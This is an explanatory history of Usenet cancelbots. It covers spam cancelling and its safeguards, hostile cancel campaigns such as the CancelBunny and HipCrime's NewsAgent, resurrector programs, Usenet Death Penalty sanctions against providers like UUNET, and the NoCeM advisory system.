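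Denninger's 50% was possible for some sites. He planned to supply some subscribers directly, and a cancel sent straight to a site could arrive before an article coming through a dozen slow servers. But well-connected sites, which passed on much of Usenet's traffic, would usually have received and forwarded the article before the cancel arrived.

A late cancel still frees disk space, which matters for large binary files, and spares people who have not yet read the newsgroup from seeing the article. It cannot recover the network capacity already used to transmit the article. Short text spam took up little disk space, so cancelling it late mainly helped readers, and it added to the traffic that servers had to handle.

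### What the recommended precautions would have caught

Skirvin told operators to build in "safeties, redundancies, internal logic checks", in addition to the local tests, notices and contact address he asked for. These precautions would have worked much better against some of the failures above than against others.

| Precaution | ARMM's loop | The Netcom bot | An innocent post that matched a pattern | Leaked cancels |
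|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test in a local newsgroup | Would have exposed it, if the bot could read its own messages there | Only if the test included innocent posts from the same provider | Unlikely to help | No help |
| Internal checks | Could have ignored the bot's own messages or stopped after a set number | Could have stopped when cancels for one site jumped | Unlikely to help, since one mistake looks like any other cancel | No help |
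| Notices to the poster and the site | Not needed, as the flood was public | Would have alerted Netcom quickly | Would have told the author, after the deletion | Would have told authors, after the deletion |
| A contact who answers | Could have shortened it | Could have shortened it | Could have restored the post | Could have stopped new cancels, but not those already spreading |

Tests and internal checks work before or during an accident and suit large or repetitive faults, but not a wrong match on a single article. Authors whose articles were cancelled that way depended on getting a notice and on somebody answering their replies, which is why people minded so much that the operator of Cosmo Roadkill never replied. A leak happens on a machine that the canceller does not run, so the only reliable precaution was to send NoCeM notices instead of cancelling, an alternative mentioned in Skirvin's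 list for operators.

Depew had taken the courteous precautions six years before Skirvin's last revision. He warned the people affected, gave his name, set a time limit and promised to respect objections. These steps could not prevent a programming error, but a cap on the number of messages would have limited the damage even if he had never found it.

Chris Lewis built such caps into a later program, a resurrector that reposted articles in the administrators' newsgroups after suspicious cancels. As Skirvin describes it, the program posted at most 30 articles in a run, which usually lasted several days, and ignored articles more than four days old. It could also add the name of the site responsible for the cancel to the repost's Path line, so that the repost would not return to that site and provoke another cancel. With the same limit of 30, ARMM would have stopped at less than a sixth of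 its actual output. Lewis could switch off the limit to undo a mass attack, but this left the program without this protection against its own errors when it was posting the most.

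## Hostile cancelbots and the counter-measures they provoked

Lewis wrote his resurrector because some people, whom Skirvin called rogue cancellers, deleted other people's articles for reasons that Usenet's administrators did not accept. Rogue cancellers used the same command as the spam cancellers, so a server that automatically carried out one kind of cancel would usually carry out the other.

CrackerBuster, the unknown person whose attack left Lewis with his first cancelbot, was an early hostile canceller. CrackerBuster disliked `alt.2600`, a newsgroup named after a hacker magazine, and declared war on it and its supporters. In December 1994 CrackerBuster cancelled every message in `alt.2600` and `alt.current-events.net-abuse`, then flooded both newsgroups with thousands of new ones. Cancelmoose announced deletions in the second newsgroup and two others, so the attack also disrupted a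 place where people would normally have reported it. Volunteers could cancel the new messages, but the earlier conversations would come back only if somebody reposted them.

### The CancelBunny

A longer campaign began the same month in `alt.religion.scientology`, where members of the Church of Scientology argued with former members and critics. On 24 December someone used an anonymous remailer in the Netherlands to post several of the church's secret teachings, which it normally revealed only to people who had spent a lot of time and money on its courses. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientologist, commented on some of the documents and said they were genuine. On 27 December a Netcom customer calling himself "Harry Jones" cancelled one of Erlich's articles, according to Lippard and Jacobsen (1995) in the magazine Skeptic.

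That cancel was easy to trace, but the later ones were not. Users named the unknown sender the CancelBunny, after the rabbit that keeps going in a battery advertisement. By mid-1995 the CancelBunny had deleted dozens of posts by critics, often citing copyright infringement. Many of the deleted posts, however, contained no copyrighted text or only short quotations. One was a Spanish court document about criminal proceedings against the church's president and other Scientologists. Jacobsen lost several posts that he considered fair use. Nobody took responsibility for the cancels, so authors had no one to dispute the copyright claims with.

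The church denied any connection. On *The Church of Scientology vs. the Net*, a web site that recorded the conflict, Newman blamed the church's members or allies. But *Hunting Rabbits, Serving Spam*, a Westword article from autumn 1995, quotes him as saying there was no proof of who was behind the cancels. He noted that some of the suspect accounts had earlier posted propaganda for Scientology.

The CancelBunny may not have been a bot. Chris Schafmeister, a graduate student and early critic of the church, thought the cancels showed "too much intelligence" to be automatic. Dick Cleek, who taught geography and computer science at the University of Wisconsin, spent one night watching a suspect connect to twenty or thirty servers in search of one that would accept a cancel, which looks like a person working by hand. Someone could have removed a few dozen chosen posts over several months without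 a program.

Providers closed the accounts they could identify, but more cancels came from elsewhere. *Copyright Terrorists*, a chapter of *net.wars* (Grossman, 1997), describes how this happened through 1995. In March, after what one victim counted as nearly two weeks of cancels, Netcom disabled the accounts involved. More cancels then came from Deltanet, a provider in southern California. According to Lippard and Jacobsen, two people had arrived at its office shortly before closing time, said they needed access immediately and paid in cash. Deltanet closed the accounts after two days. From early April the sender used open news servers, which let anyone post without an account, and falsified the name of the machine the messages came from. Many cancels that spring appeared to come from Demon Internet in Britain, but investigators eventually traced them to an open server in Dublin.

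Cleek belonged to a group of volunteers called the Rabbit Hunters, who compared server logs and traced the cancels to an account at Kaiwan, another Californian provider. Kaiwan disabled the account, but cancels kept arriving from new ones. The group gave its findings to the FBI, though Cleek had second thoughts about involving the authorities. No charges had followed when Westword went to press. Skirvin wrote that virtually every hunt for a rogue canceller ended with the cancels stopping, but his own entry on the CancelBunny reports that new ones kept appearing after hunters had found several.

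### Lazarus

Closing accounts did nothing for the posts that had already disappeared, and readers often could not tell that anything was missing. Schafmeister suggested a program that would announce every cancel in the newsgroup. Homer Wilson Smith, who followed Scientology's teachings independently of the church, wrote it and called it Lazarus. As Grossman describes the design, it worked in three steps:

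1. The program ran at a site that ignored cancels.
2. It compared the thousands of cancels arriving in the `control` newsgroup each day with the server's log of article headers, looking for articles posted to `alt.religion.scientology`.
3. When it found a match, it posted a notice with the available details of the deleted article and any comment from the canceller.

Smith could have made Lazarus restore the articles, but some authors had cancelled their own posts, so he left the decision to people. Regular participants responded to the CancelBunny by reposting whatever it had deleted. The design also made the sites that refused all cancels useful to people elsewhere, because these sites still had a record of what other servers had deleted.

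The Lazarus reports could be long. In June 1996, one subscriber to the Cypherpunks list mentioned reports of 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 lines. Someone replied that Smith had since adjusted the program, and that the reports no longer contained enough information to show who had sent a cancel. Readers could still learn from them that an article was gone.

The cancels also attracted readers, so if the CancelBunny wanted to keep the documents obscure, the campaign failed. Cleek estimated that 65,000 to 75,000 people a month read the newsgroup in 1995, and guessed that half of the people there had come because the cancels outraged them. He was outraged himself, but Skirvin also connected the newsgroup's popularity with the cancels.

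In January 1995 Helena Kobrin, a lawyer for the church, openly sent a different kind of message, an "rmgroup", which asked servers to drop the entire newsgroup. It had no lasting effect, because most sites created newsgroups automatically but did not delete them that way, and several well-known users promptly sent messages to create the newsgroup again. An rmgroup was about as easy to send as a cancel, and removing a whole newsgroup would have done far more damage than any single cancel, but at most sites a person had to approve the removal first.

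In May 1996 somebody began flooding the newsgroup with short excerpts from the church's promotional material. Grossman gives an estimate of 20,000 messages by the end of July. Newman recorded more than twenty accounts or pseudonyms and dated the last of the messages to about 19 December. Readers first tried to filter out the flood. Scientologists are not supposed to say the name of Xenu, a figure in the church's secret teachings, so one participant proposed putting it in the subject line of every genuine post. This mostly worked, presumably because the flooders were unwilling to copy the name, but newcomers did not know they had to use it. Later the volunteers who cancelled ordinary spam removed most of the worst of the flood, and the newsgroup came to depend on cancels after fighting them for a year and a half.

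### Ellisd

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Soon after Congress passed it, an anonymous Netcom user known as ellisd set out to cancel every post in the `alt.sex` newsgroups and `alt.binaries.pictures.erotica`, calling the posts "indecent filth".

Netcom closed the account within hours. Ellisd went on sending cancels from other machines, forged to look as if they came from the closed account. The cancels stopped a couple of days later. According to Skirvin, ellisd's only real effect was to show that Usenet would not tolerate the cancelling of "morally questionable" material. One person's attack may be too little evidence for that conclusion, but ellisd gave the kind of reason that opponents of spam cancels had warned about, and administrators rejected it almost at once.

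### Cancelling the complaints

Kevin Lipsitz, who called himself "Krazy Kevin" in his advertisements, cancelled posts in `news.admin.net-abuse.misc` about his spam. He reasoned that providers would find it harder to shut him down if the complaints disappeared. The people behind Crusader, a neo-Nazi email sent several times to an enormous number of addresses, likewise cancelled posts by the volunteers trying to trace it. Those volunteers moved their discussion to a temporary mailing list, where cancels could not reach it. They traced the email as far as a hacked computer in Italy but never found who was responsible. The mailings and the cancels eventually stopped.

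Lewis responded to Lipsitz with a program called Dave the Resurrector. Skirvin suggested the name, after Dave Hayes, the administrator who ignored all cancels. Unlike Lazarus, which only notified readers that an article was gone, the program saved copies of articles in the `news.admin.net-abuse` newsgroups and reposted any that were cancelled, with the cancel message attached at the end.

Dave could not distinguish an author's own cancel from a forged one, because anyone could put the author's name on a cancel. Lewis therefore had it repost nearly every cancelled article, so people in these newsgroups could no longer easily withdraw their own posts. An author could prevent a repost by including the header line for opting out of archiving, but only when first posting the article. A cancel might also work if it arrived before Dave had saved a copy.

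Skirvin describes several further precautions. Each repost's ID contained a random number, so an attacker could not use the ID first, as spammers could with the predictable IDs of spam cancels. Dave also removed all newsgroups outside `news.admin` from a repost's header. Otherwise the bot might have started an endless exchange with one that enforced another newsgroup's rules, or protected the posts in any quarrel whose participants added an administrators' newsgroup to them.

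Attackers could exploit the limit of 30 reposts in a run. If someone cancelled 31 articles, the last one would stay deleted until Lewis noticed the attack and lifted the limit.

Dave had a clearer mandate than any spam cancelbot. The charters of the `news.admin.net-abuse` newsgroups, which set out their purpose and rules, provided for Dave or a similar program to repost articles after unauthorised cancels. But Lewis decided which spam cancellers counted as authorised, and he was himself the best known of them. The charters allowed someone else to run a replacement, though nobody seems to have needed one by 1999.

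### September 1996

The largest of these attacks in the surviving figures copied the spam cancellers' conventions. Its cancels had pseudosites, invented names that servers could use to identify the reason for a cancellation. One of the new names was `geekcancel`, used in the `comp` newsgroups. Others were built from slurs against Jews and gay people.

*Cancelbots in the news* (1996), a San Francisco Examiner story forwarded to the Cypherpunks list by a reader, reported that attackers had deleted more than 30,000 messages from newsgroups used by gay people, Jews, Muslims, feminists and other groups. The story appeared on Saturday 28 September and dated the attack to "during the weekend", presumably the previous one. If the attackers deleted all 30,000 messages in two days, their rate was nearly twice Lewis's busiest monthly average.

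A provider in Tulsa, Oklahoma, cut off a customer it held responsible for some of the cancels and gave information to the federal authorities. The FBI would not confirm an investigation. Jonah Seiger of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, said that no laws prohibited such attacks, but Westword had said a year earlier that cancelling another person's message could be a felony. Skirvin advised victims not to call in the authorities, because any judgment would set a precedent. He did not say whom the precedent might hurt, but a ruling against forged cancels could also have applied to the spam cancellers.

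Blocking only the established names did not protect a site from cancels that used invented labels. Once administrators had seen the invented labels, they could easily recognise the hostile cancels and could probably work out more easily which articles to restore. The cancels stopped after a few days, and Lewis reposted nearly all of the deleted messages. Readers still lost several days of conversation, and the reposts appeared out of order, long after people had expected an answer.

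Similar attacks followed. One hit `news.lists.nocem`, where volunteers published advisory notices about spam, and led the large provider UUNet to close its open news port. Many other sites did the same. Skirvin wrote that most rogue cancels came through open servers, which administrators had originally provided to help articles spread and keep Usenet welcoming. Most people approved of closing them. The closures made it harder to post without an account, both for attackers and for legitimate users who depended on open servers.

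### HipCrime's NewsAgent

An anonymous programmer called HipCrime then made hostile cancelling available to people who could not have written a cancelbot. HipCrime's program, NewsAgent, was free for anyone to download and could cancel articles by author or subject. It could also act as a resurrector, monitoring its user's own articles and reposting any that somebody removed.

HipCrime justified the program with the slogan "if one may cancel, all may cancel". The first targets were moderated newsgroups, anything to do with administration, and whatever else HipCrime disliked. Some of the administrators' established enemies joined in. Skirvin reports that, to their surprise, their cancels soon stopped working because too many sites knew how to deal with them. By then some administrators were using software such as Cleanfeed, which could recognise features shared by all the cancels in an attack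 and ignore those cancels.

Newer versions of HipCrime's NewsAgent posted long random texts with a Supersedes header, which marked them as replacements for other people's articles. Servers that accepted a replacement deleted the original, and the newsgroup filled with nonsense. Skirvin considered this more destructive than a cancel and harder to trace, but the volunteers cancelled the false replacements almost immediately and reposted the originals.

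Administrators who had installed Hayes's change to InterNetNews were already protected against the second method, because the change rejected replacements as well as cancels.

HipCrime also wrote versions that sent other control messages, creating thousands of bogus newsgroups on unattended servers. In May 2001 an administrator in Dublin complained of receiving 20 to 30 requests to create newsgroups in a batch. Allbery (2001), in *hipcrime groups?*, told him to "let your news server ignore them all". Allbery did not expect to stop HipCrime from sending the requests, which was unnecessary if servers ignored them.

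Older copies of NewsAgent were harder to deal with, because many people had them and HipCrime could not have recalled them. When odd cancel messages came up on a mailing list for Python programmers, one participant blamed HipCrime and pointed to thousands of rogue cancels sent from one address on eleven days in December 2001. Skirvin had written two years earlier that the then-current version no longer issued cancels, so the sender may have been somebody else with an old copy, or HipCrime may have gone back to sending cancels.

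### "If one may cancel, all may cancel"

The slogan is short enough to hide a step. Spelled out, the argument for deleting whatever one likes would be:

1. The spam cancellers have no authority over authors or servers that other users lack.
2. The spam cancellers may nevertheless cancel other people's articles.
3. So anyone may cancel other people's articles.
4. Permission to cancel does not depend on which article it is, or on the canceller's reasons and conduct.
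5. So anyone may cancel any article.

The spam cancellers could accept the first three steps, since none of them held an office and in principle anyone who followed the conventions could join them. They rejected the fourth. In their view, people could cancel an article if it exceeded the volume limit, but had to announce the deletion and listen to complaints. They did not think this entitled anyone to cancel articles within the limit.

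HipCrime's supporters could fairly have criticised the spam cancellers because their conditions were not binding in practice. The cancellers had written the conditions themselves, the operator of Cosmo Roadkill broke the one about complaints without having to stop, and others resisted exempting the `free` newsgroups. These criticisms justify enforcing the conditions, or no longer honouring cancels from people who ignore them, but not deleting a stranger's posts about gardening.

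Some people used the slogan in a second way, to argue that all cancels were wrong and that enough abuse would force sites to turn them off. Timothy May and Dave Hayes also rejected cancels, but they preferred that sites ignore them, which affected only a site's own users and anyone who relied on it for news. NewsAgent deleted the posts of people who had never cancelled anything, to put pressure on administrators. It also targeted moderated newsgroups, where an argument about outsiders did not apply because the moderators had official standing to remove posts. Skirvin noticed that people who used the slogan generally cancelled the posts of their declared enemies, which suggests that for many of them it was an excuse.

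The campaign to make sites abandon cancels still partly succeeded. Templeton reported in *How to authenticate cancel messages today* that some sites were ignoring all cancels, including valid ones, to protect themselves from malicious ones. He also complained about waves of reposts by people who thought they were helping the victims.

### Why the attacks grew and what limited them

The table compares the attacks by size and duration.

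| Attack | Recorded size | Duration | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrackerBuster | every message in two newsgroups, then thousands of added ones | not recorded | volunteers cleaned up |
| CancelBunny | dozens of posts by mid-1995 | from December 1994, with repeated returns | closed accounts, public notices and reposts |
| Ellisd | aimed at two families of sex newsgroups | a few days | Netcom closed the account; the later cancels stopped within days |
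| False pseudosites | more than 30,000 messages | a few days, with later repeats | a provider cut off one customer; Lewis reposted the messages |
| NewsAgent | thousands of cancels in December 2001 alone | from the late 1990s to at least 2001 | sites ignored the cancels; volunteers reposted articles |

The attack with the fewest recorded deletions was one of the hardest to end. The removal of a few selected posts from one newsgroup was much harder to notice than a flood of 30,000 cancels, which was obvious and had common features that a filter could match. The victims needed Lazarus to know that their posts had been removed.

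In nearly every case, it mattered that identities were easy to replace. Closing an account stopped the CancelBunny for a few days at most, because the CancelBunny could pay another provider in cash or post through an open server without an account. Automation increased the number of deletions. After Phrack and HipCrime published cancelbots, more people could delete messages this way, and the volunteers could no longer keep such tools from inexperienced users. Attackers could also copy whatever made a cancel look legitimate, such as a pseudosite or a claim about copyright, since nothing connected these marks to a particular person.

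The most effective counter-measures worked without finding the attacker. Reposting cancelled messages reduced the damage, and sites that ignored hostile cancels suffered no direct damage from them. Tracing the attacker was slower and often only made them switch providers, though it may have discouraged attackers less persistent than the CancelBunny.

Goldman, then writing as Eric Schlachter, had forecast much of this in the mid-1990s in *War of the Cancelbots*. In his hypothetical, Tom runs a bot that deletes every post Harry makes. Goldman expected Harry to look for a technical remedy instead of a legal one. Harry might cancel Tom's cancel messages or run a protective cancelbot of his own. Each side would then improve its programs in "a constant spiral of escalating technologies".

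He was right that people would turn to programs before courts, and that attackers and defenders would copy each other. But cancelling a cancel would not have helped Harry much, because a server that had already deleted his article had no command to restore it, so he would have needed a resurrector. The escalation also depended on servers continuing to carry out cancels. Once a site stopped doing so, cancels from either side had no effect there, and HipCrime had to look for another command that the site still carried out.

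Goldman also wrote that he was a little surprised to have seen so little abuse of such an effective tool. He thought this restraint might show that shared norms could do more than laws. He knew of the CancelBunny, but he was writing before ellisd and the attack of September 1996. Most people on Usenet probably disapproved of hostile cancels, and volunteers traced and reversed them. But disapproval could not prevent an attack when one person with a program could delete thousands of messages in a weekend.

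## Sanctions against whole internet providers

Administrators had a heavier sanction, the Usenet Death Penalty, for providers that were slow to close the accounts of spammers and rogue cancellers. In its passive form, each participating site stops accepting articles from the provider. In its active form, outsiders cancel everything the provider's customers post, on every server that carries out cancels. The Jargon File's entry *Usenet Death Penalty* also mentions a partial penalty covering only certain newsgroups or hierarchies.

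According to Skirvin, people widely accepted the passive form as a matter for the sites involved, but the active form was much more controversial. A site that refuses a provider's articles is deciding what its own machines will carry. An active penalty also affects sites whose administrators have never heard of the dispute. It abandons the volume rule too, since someone who posts one article to one newsgroup loses it because of which internet provider they use.

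### From complaint to enforcement

Skirvin's guide and Froomkin (2003), in *Habermas@Discourse.net*, a law review article on how internet communities make rules, describe much the same procedure:

1. A provider lets abuse continue for weeks, and administrators send it warnings.
2. Someone calls for a penalty in `news.admin.net-abuse.usenet`. Anyone may do this, and the other readers may ignore the call or discuss it.
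3. If the discussion ends in consensus, the organisers usually post a notice and email it to every address they know at the provider.
4. The provider has a week (five business days, in Froomkin's version) to fix the problem or show that it will change its policies.
5. If it does neither, volunteers cancel all its articles until the abuse stops.

### UUNET, August 1997

UUNET, then the world's largest internet provider, sold dial-up access both directly and through other companies. At 5 p.m. Pacific time on 1 August 1997, a loose coalition of administrators began cancelling articles posted from UUNET dial-up accounts. CNN's *Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty'* (1997) quotes the coalition's spokesman, Dennis McClain-Furmansky, as saying that UUNET had answered complaints only with excuses. Brian Moore, who looked after the news feed at a British site, had sent about fifty complaints in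 a week and received form letters. He had also cancelled hundreds of pornographic advertisements in a newsgroup for people recovering from sexual abuse.

One of the administrators said that his system had just handled a million messages for the first time, presumably in a day. Of these, 40% were spam, 40% were cancels and 20% were legitimate. McClain-Furmansky said that about half of the cancels were for spam from UUNET's dial-up users. If each cancel removed one message, those users had posted about 200,000 messages, roughly equal to the number of legitimate ones.

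On 5 August, UUNET (1997) announced that it would trace the sources of spam, refuse news articles from senders it could not identify, and stop relaying mail for outsiders. It called the penalty a misunderstanding, said it believed the cancels were illegal, and promised to refer the matter to law enforcement. It also said that more than 99% of its spam investigations involved a reseller, and that it helped identify the spammer but left the punishment to the reseller. This may be why UUNET considered itself strict while the people complaining saw nothing happen.

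The organisers called off the penalty on 6 August because less spam was coming from UUNET. Opponents of the penalty then cancelled the message announcing its end, which kept many people from seeing it.

UUNET did not say how many innocent customers had lost articles. Some may have been customers of companies the activists approved of, such as EarthLink, whose customers dialled in through UUNET and whose efforts against spam McClain-Furmansky had praised. UUNET's own remedy also hurt bystanders, because single-user dial-up customers could not post through its news servers at all until it had a way to authenticate them. UUNET called this restriction temporary but gave no end date, whereas the cancels had lasted five days.

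It is doubtful that UUNET reformed for long. Its press release advertised a mailbox for reporting spam, but two days later a network operator posting as wb8foz (1997) wrote in *Re: spam relaying by the big boys* that the address had stopped being valid late the week before. In December, Rothschild (1997) told other operators in *Attack of the Killer Spam* about an influx of spam from UUNET's dial-up users over the previous few weeks. Brandon Allbery (1999) wrote in *Re: The New Bible of Dating!!* that UUNET would "clean up their act a little, briefly" after each threat and then go back to its old ways. (This Allbery was a system administrator at Carnegie Mellon University, not the co-author of the later news standard.) Rothschild and Brandon Allbery were complaining about email, though, so Usenet spam from UUNET could have stayed low.

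### CompuServe, Netcom and Excite@Home

The penalty against CompuServe was shorter. On 18 November 1997, volunteers began cancelling its customers' articles, including those from customers who had not spammed. They stopped the next day, after the company had taken measures against spam and adopted a new acceptable-use policy that covered it.

Netcom gave in before anyone sent a cancel. On 13 February 1998 the activist Doug Mackall posted a warning that the penalty would start on 23 February. Netcom had 500,000 customers, many of whom used Usenet, and its vice president for marketing said it took the threat very seriously. Netcom installed software to stop bulk posting. According to InternetNews' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998), Mackall said fewer than half a dozen customers had been posting 20,000 to 40,000 copies of spam a day. Even the lower figure is more than twice as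 many messages as Chris Lewis cancelled on an average day at his busiest. Within a week, by Mackall's account, Netcom dropped from among the three largest sources of spam to below the top twenty.

Excite@Home sold internet access over television cable. Spammers liked its fast connections, and they could route their messages through other customers' computers to hide their origin. David Ritz, a volunteer in Milwaukee, organised a penalty after the company failed to respond to complaints. A reader's comment on Slashdot (2000) quotes the notice, which set the deadline at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 18 January 2000.

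InternetNews' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* (2000) reported that tens of thousands of servers would carry out the cancels, but not those of America Online and EarthLink. Ritz conceded that two Canadian companies selling the service, Rogers and Shaw, generally dealt well with complaints, but the penalty would cover their customers too. The founder of a group of 250 @Home users in Connecticut still urged its members to support the penalty. Ritz's side expected a fix to be expensive and perhaps to require new hardware. @Home began scanning customers' computers for the misconfigured software that spammers were using, and the organisers called off the penalty on 18 January, before any customer lost an article.

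### Whether the threat did most of the work

Skirvin thought the active penalty was "more politically than technically effective" and that the threat alone made most providers clean up. The main cases and three lesser ones only partly support this.

| Provider | Date | Did volunteers send cancels? | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prodigy | by October 1996 | yes | not stated |
| Bell Atlantic | summer 1997 | no | acted at once when warned |
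| UUNET | August 1997 | yes, for five days | new controls on news and mail |
| CompuServe | November 1997 | yes, for about a day | new policy and anti-spam measures |
| Netcom | February 1998 | no | filtering software |
| VSNL and SILNET, India | December 1999 | yes | blocked the route a rogue canceller was using |
| Excite@Home | January 2000 | no | scans of customers' computers |

Three of the seven penalties were threatened but never imposed. The real share was probably higher, because a provider that gave in after a private warning was less likely to make the news. CNN mentioned Bell Atlantic only because McClain-Furmansky used it as a contrast to UUNET.

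But the threats were not independent of the penalties that volunteers carried out. Netcom and Excite@Home had both seen what happened to UUNET, and Netcom might have taken Mackall less seriously if nobody had ever followed through. Volunteers had been doing so for some time. Brown (1996), in *Re: a public complaint against WorkGroup Solutions Inc.*, already described penalties as extremely effective and said that they seldom lasted more than 24 hours. (CNN called the action against UUNET the first cancelbot attack on a large provider, apparently overlooking Prodigy.)

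The threats' effect on the amount of spam is harder to measure. Mackall's ranking covers a single week and comes from the person who made the threat. UUNET's executives said they had been planning to act against spammers anyway, which may have been true, though they had an obvious reason to say it. The total amount of spam also seems to have changed little. Spam and cancels made up 80% of one system's messages in August 1997, and Lewis's estimate for April 1998, after the actions against UUNET, CompuServe and Netcom, was still as high as 80%. The figures do not measure quite the same thing, but they show no sign of a large decline. Spammers could move to another provider, but the volume might have grown further without the penalties.

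### Punishing customers to move a provider

The best argument for a collective sanction is that only the provider knew who its customers were, could close their accounts, and could stop a message before it reached other servers. Netcom needed to restrain about one customer in 100,000. Cancelbots removed the same people's spam every day without giving them any reason to stop. Polite complaints had also failed, if Moore's fifty complaints are typical.

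Bell (1998), in *Netcom faces Usenet Death Penalty*, called the penalty "self-regulation at its best". Tom Bell worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and saw the penalty as an alternative to government control. He objected to reporters who called it automatic, because each administrator was free to ignore the cancels. He added that because administrators had this choice, one who carried out a penalty without considering the reasons for it was arguably negligent.

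By that standard, most administrators were probably negligent. Bell himself quotes Paul Vixie, who honoured these cancels but did not send them, as telling Wired that most news administrators didn't know what a cancel message was. Bell's argument therefore fits a passive penalty better than an active one, because an administrator has to choose the passive one.

*The Usenet Blockade* (MacKinnon, 1998) argues that "death penalty" was the wrong name and compares the sanction to a blockade or siege, an economic attack meant to make a government police its own territory. The comparison explains why harm to innocent customers was so hard to avoid. McClain-Furmansky said the purpose was to "mobilize the user base" so that customers would pressure UUNET. If the volunteers had kept cancelling only the spam, the other customers would have had nothing to complain about. The penalty therefore used innocent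 people as a means of pressure, which is harder to defend than harming them by accident.

Dave Hayes called the action against UUNET the worst censorship the Net had seen. Brad Templeton, criticizing blacklists of email providers, wrote that people who regulate communication have a duty not to take the easiest way out, or even the most effective one. His criticism also applies to the UUNET case.

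The customers also had no hearing. Froomkin tested the procedure against Jürgen Habermas's theory that rules are legitimate only if everyone affected can take part in making them. He thought the penalty might pass, since a public debate usually came first and most participants agreed, but he rated it below Usenet's procedure for creating newsgroups. In practice, few of those affected could have taken part. The notice went to the provider, so a customer had to come across the right newsgroup within a week to join the debate. Once the penalty began, volunteers would cancel a customer's protest along with everything else, unless the customer posted it through another provider.

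Defenders of the penalty replied, in their own guide, which Froomkin quotes, that the enforcers acted under a kind of licence from the majority of administrators. These administrators, they said, watched the enforcers constantly and would shut them down if they broke the code of conduct. The case of Cosmo Roadkill counts against this, since nobody managed to shut that bot down.

Courts could have heard both sides, but many network operators had little faith in them. During the Netcom dispute, one operator wrote that spam was a matter for the legal system. In *How to document threats from pro or anti spam terrorists?* (Linneweh, 1998), Barry Shein replies that the legal system had "failed, utterly", and Henry Linneweh adds that using it would amount to admitting technical incompetence. Five weeks later, EarthLink won a $2 million judgment against Cyber Promotions, a notorious sender of bulk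 email. The judgment also barred the company and its founder from a long list of spamming practices. It punished only the offender, but it covered just one company, and InternetNews' *EarthLink Wins $2 Million Judgment Against Cyber Promotions* (1998) called it "anybody's guess" whether that company was finished. The United States had no federal law on email spam until 2003.

### The moratorium of April 1998

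Lewis and about forty other volunteers then stopped cancelling spam to pressure providers into filtering it on their own systems. He announced the decision on 31 March 1998, and it took effect on 3 April for "an indefinite period". InternetNews quotes him as saying that the cancellers had always wanted their work to become unnecessary, but that too many providers relied on them to clean up. The group expected little change at sites that followed NoCeM's advisory notices, but expected other servers to slow down and possibly crash.

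The strike was easier to justify than a death penalty because nobody was entitled to the volunteers' work and the strikers deleted no one's articles. But it relied on similar pressure, since readers at unprepared sites would suffer until their providers did something.

The crisis mostly did not happen. Some servers and small providers without filters crashed, and spam may have permanently ruined some `alt` newsgroups, but Usenet as a whole kept working. The strikers went back to work after two weeks. Lewis said that the protest had raised awareness and pushed smaller providers and administrators to install filters. But the strike failed by the group's own standard, because providers had not taken over enough of the work to make spam cancels unnecessary.

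The strike is weak evidence that Usenet did not need the cancelbots. Cosmo Roadkill, which by Skirvin's account did most of the cancelling, never stopped, so the strikers may have withdrawn less than half of the cancels. Many sites already had filters or refused cancels, and two weeks gave spammers little time to take advantage. The crashes are also weak evidence that Usenet did need the cancelbots, since they happened at the sites with the least protection of their own. A better test would have stopped every canceller, including Cosmo, and compared the spam that readers saw on filtered and unfiltered servers before and during the strike.

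## Advice, signatures and local filters in place of outside deletion

Before the strike, Lewis's group recommended that sites use NoCeM, which replaced deletion with advice. Where servers carry out cancels automatically, a cancelled article disappears and readers there have no say. With NoCeM, the issuer of a notice lists articles that people may not want to read, and nothing happens unless a recipient acts on the list.

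Other programmers kept the cancel command but required proof that the sender was entitled to use it. Many administrators stopped relying on outsiders to delete spam and filtered it themselves. Some tried to start again with Usenet II, a network restricted to well-run sites.

### NoCeM

Cancelmoose wrote the NoCeM software for readers (the name sounds like "No See 'Em"). A notice is an ordinary article that lists the Message-IDs of other articles and gives a type, such as `spam`. The issuer signs it with PGP. Anyone can check the signature with the issuer's published key, but only someone with the matching private key can produce it. InterNetNews' *perl-nocem*, a manual page from June 2026, describes how a server handles notices:

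1. The administrator decides which issuers to trust and installs their public keys. A new server has no keys, so it acts on nobody's notices.
2. In a settings file, the administrator lists the types of notice to accept from each issuer. The line `bleachbot@httrack.com:spam,site` accepts two types from one issuer.
3. When a notice arrives in the newsgroup `news.lists.filters`, the program checks its signature against the installed keys.
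4. If the signature is valid and the settings file includes that issuer and type, the program deletes the listed articles from that server.

Administrators can add exceptions, for instance to keep everything posted to a certain newsgroup. They can also have the program save a copy of each article it deletes, sorted by issuer and type, to check for false positives.

Readers could use NoCeM without their administrator's help if their newsreader supported it, as Gnus did. The Gnus Manual's *NoCeM* page lists six issuers trusted by default and calls them "fine, upstanding citizens all of them". Lewis and an automated version of Cancelmoose were on the list, as was Richard Depew, whose ARMM had flooded `news.admin.policy` in 1993. Readers could remove anyone from the list. Skirvin pointed out that they could even use a notice to find the listed articles and read them first.

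Few other newsreaders adopted NoCeM, so most of its users were administrators. The notices were therefore advice to administrators, but not to their readers, who could not recover an article the server had deleted even if they disagreed with the issuer. Readers could at least complain to the administrator who had chosen to trust that issuer.

Some issuers let administrators choose how much risk of false positives to accept. *NoCeM* (faq, 2024), a monthly guide posted under the name "faq", listed six active issuers in January 2024. One of them, a French program called "nono le petit robot", sorted spam into four types by that risk. The guide recommended the most reliable type for all servers but warned that in a newsgroup such as `fr.soc.politique`, using the two least reliable types might look like censorship. The guide also recommended Bleachbot, which still looked for spam with a Breidbart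 Index of 20 or more.

### What advice gives up

Suppose Usenet has 100 servers with 1,000 readers each. Ninety servers carry out cancels, and 30 follow a particular NoCeM issuer. If the issuer correctly identifies a spam article, a NoCeM notice spares 30,000 readers from seeing it, while a cancel would spare 90,000. If the issuer is wrong, the same numbers of readers lose a legitimate article. Replacing binding deletion with advice doesn't make the issuer more accurate, but it limits both the protection and the errors to those who subscribe.

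Subscribers have a better remedy for a careless issuer, because they can drop that issuer and keep the rest. This would only partly have solved the problem of Cosmo Roadkill, an issuer so prolific that a site dropping it would have seen most of the spam again.

A server whose administrator did nothing still got the protection of cancels, along with their mistakes. NoCeM has no effect on such a server, although the readers there may need help more than most.

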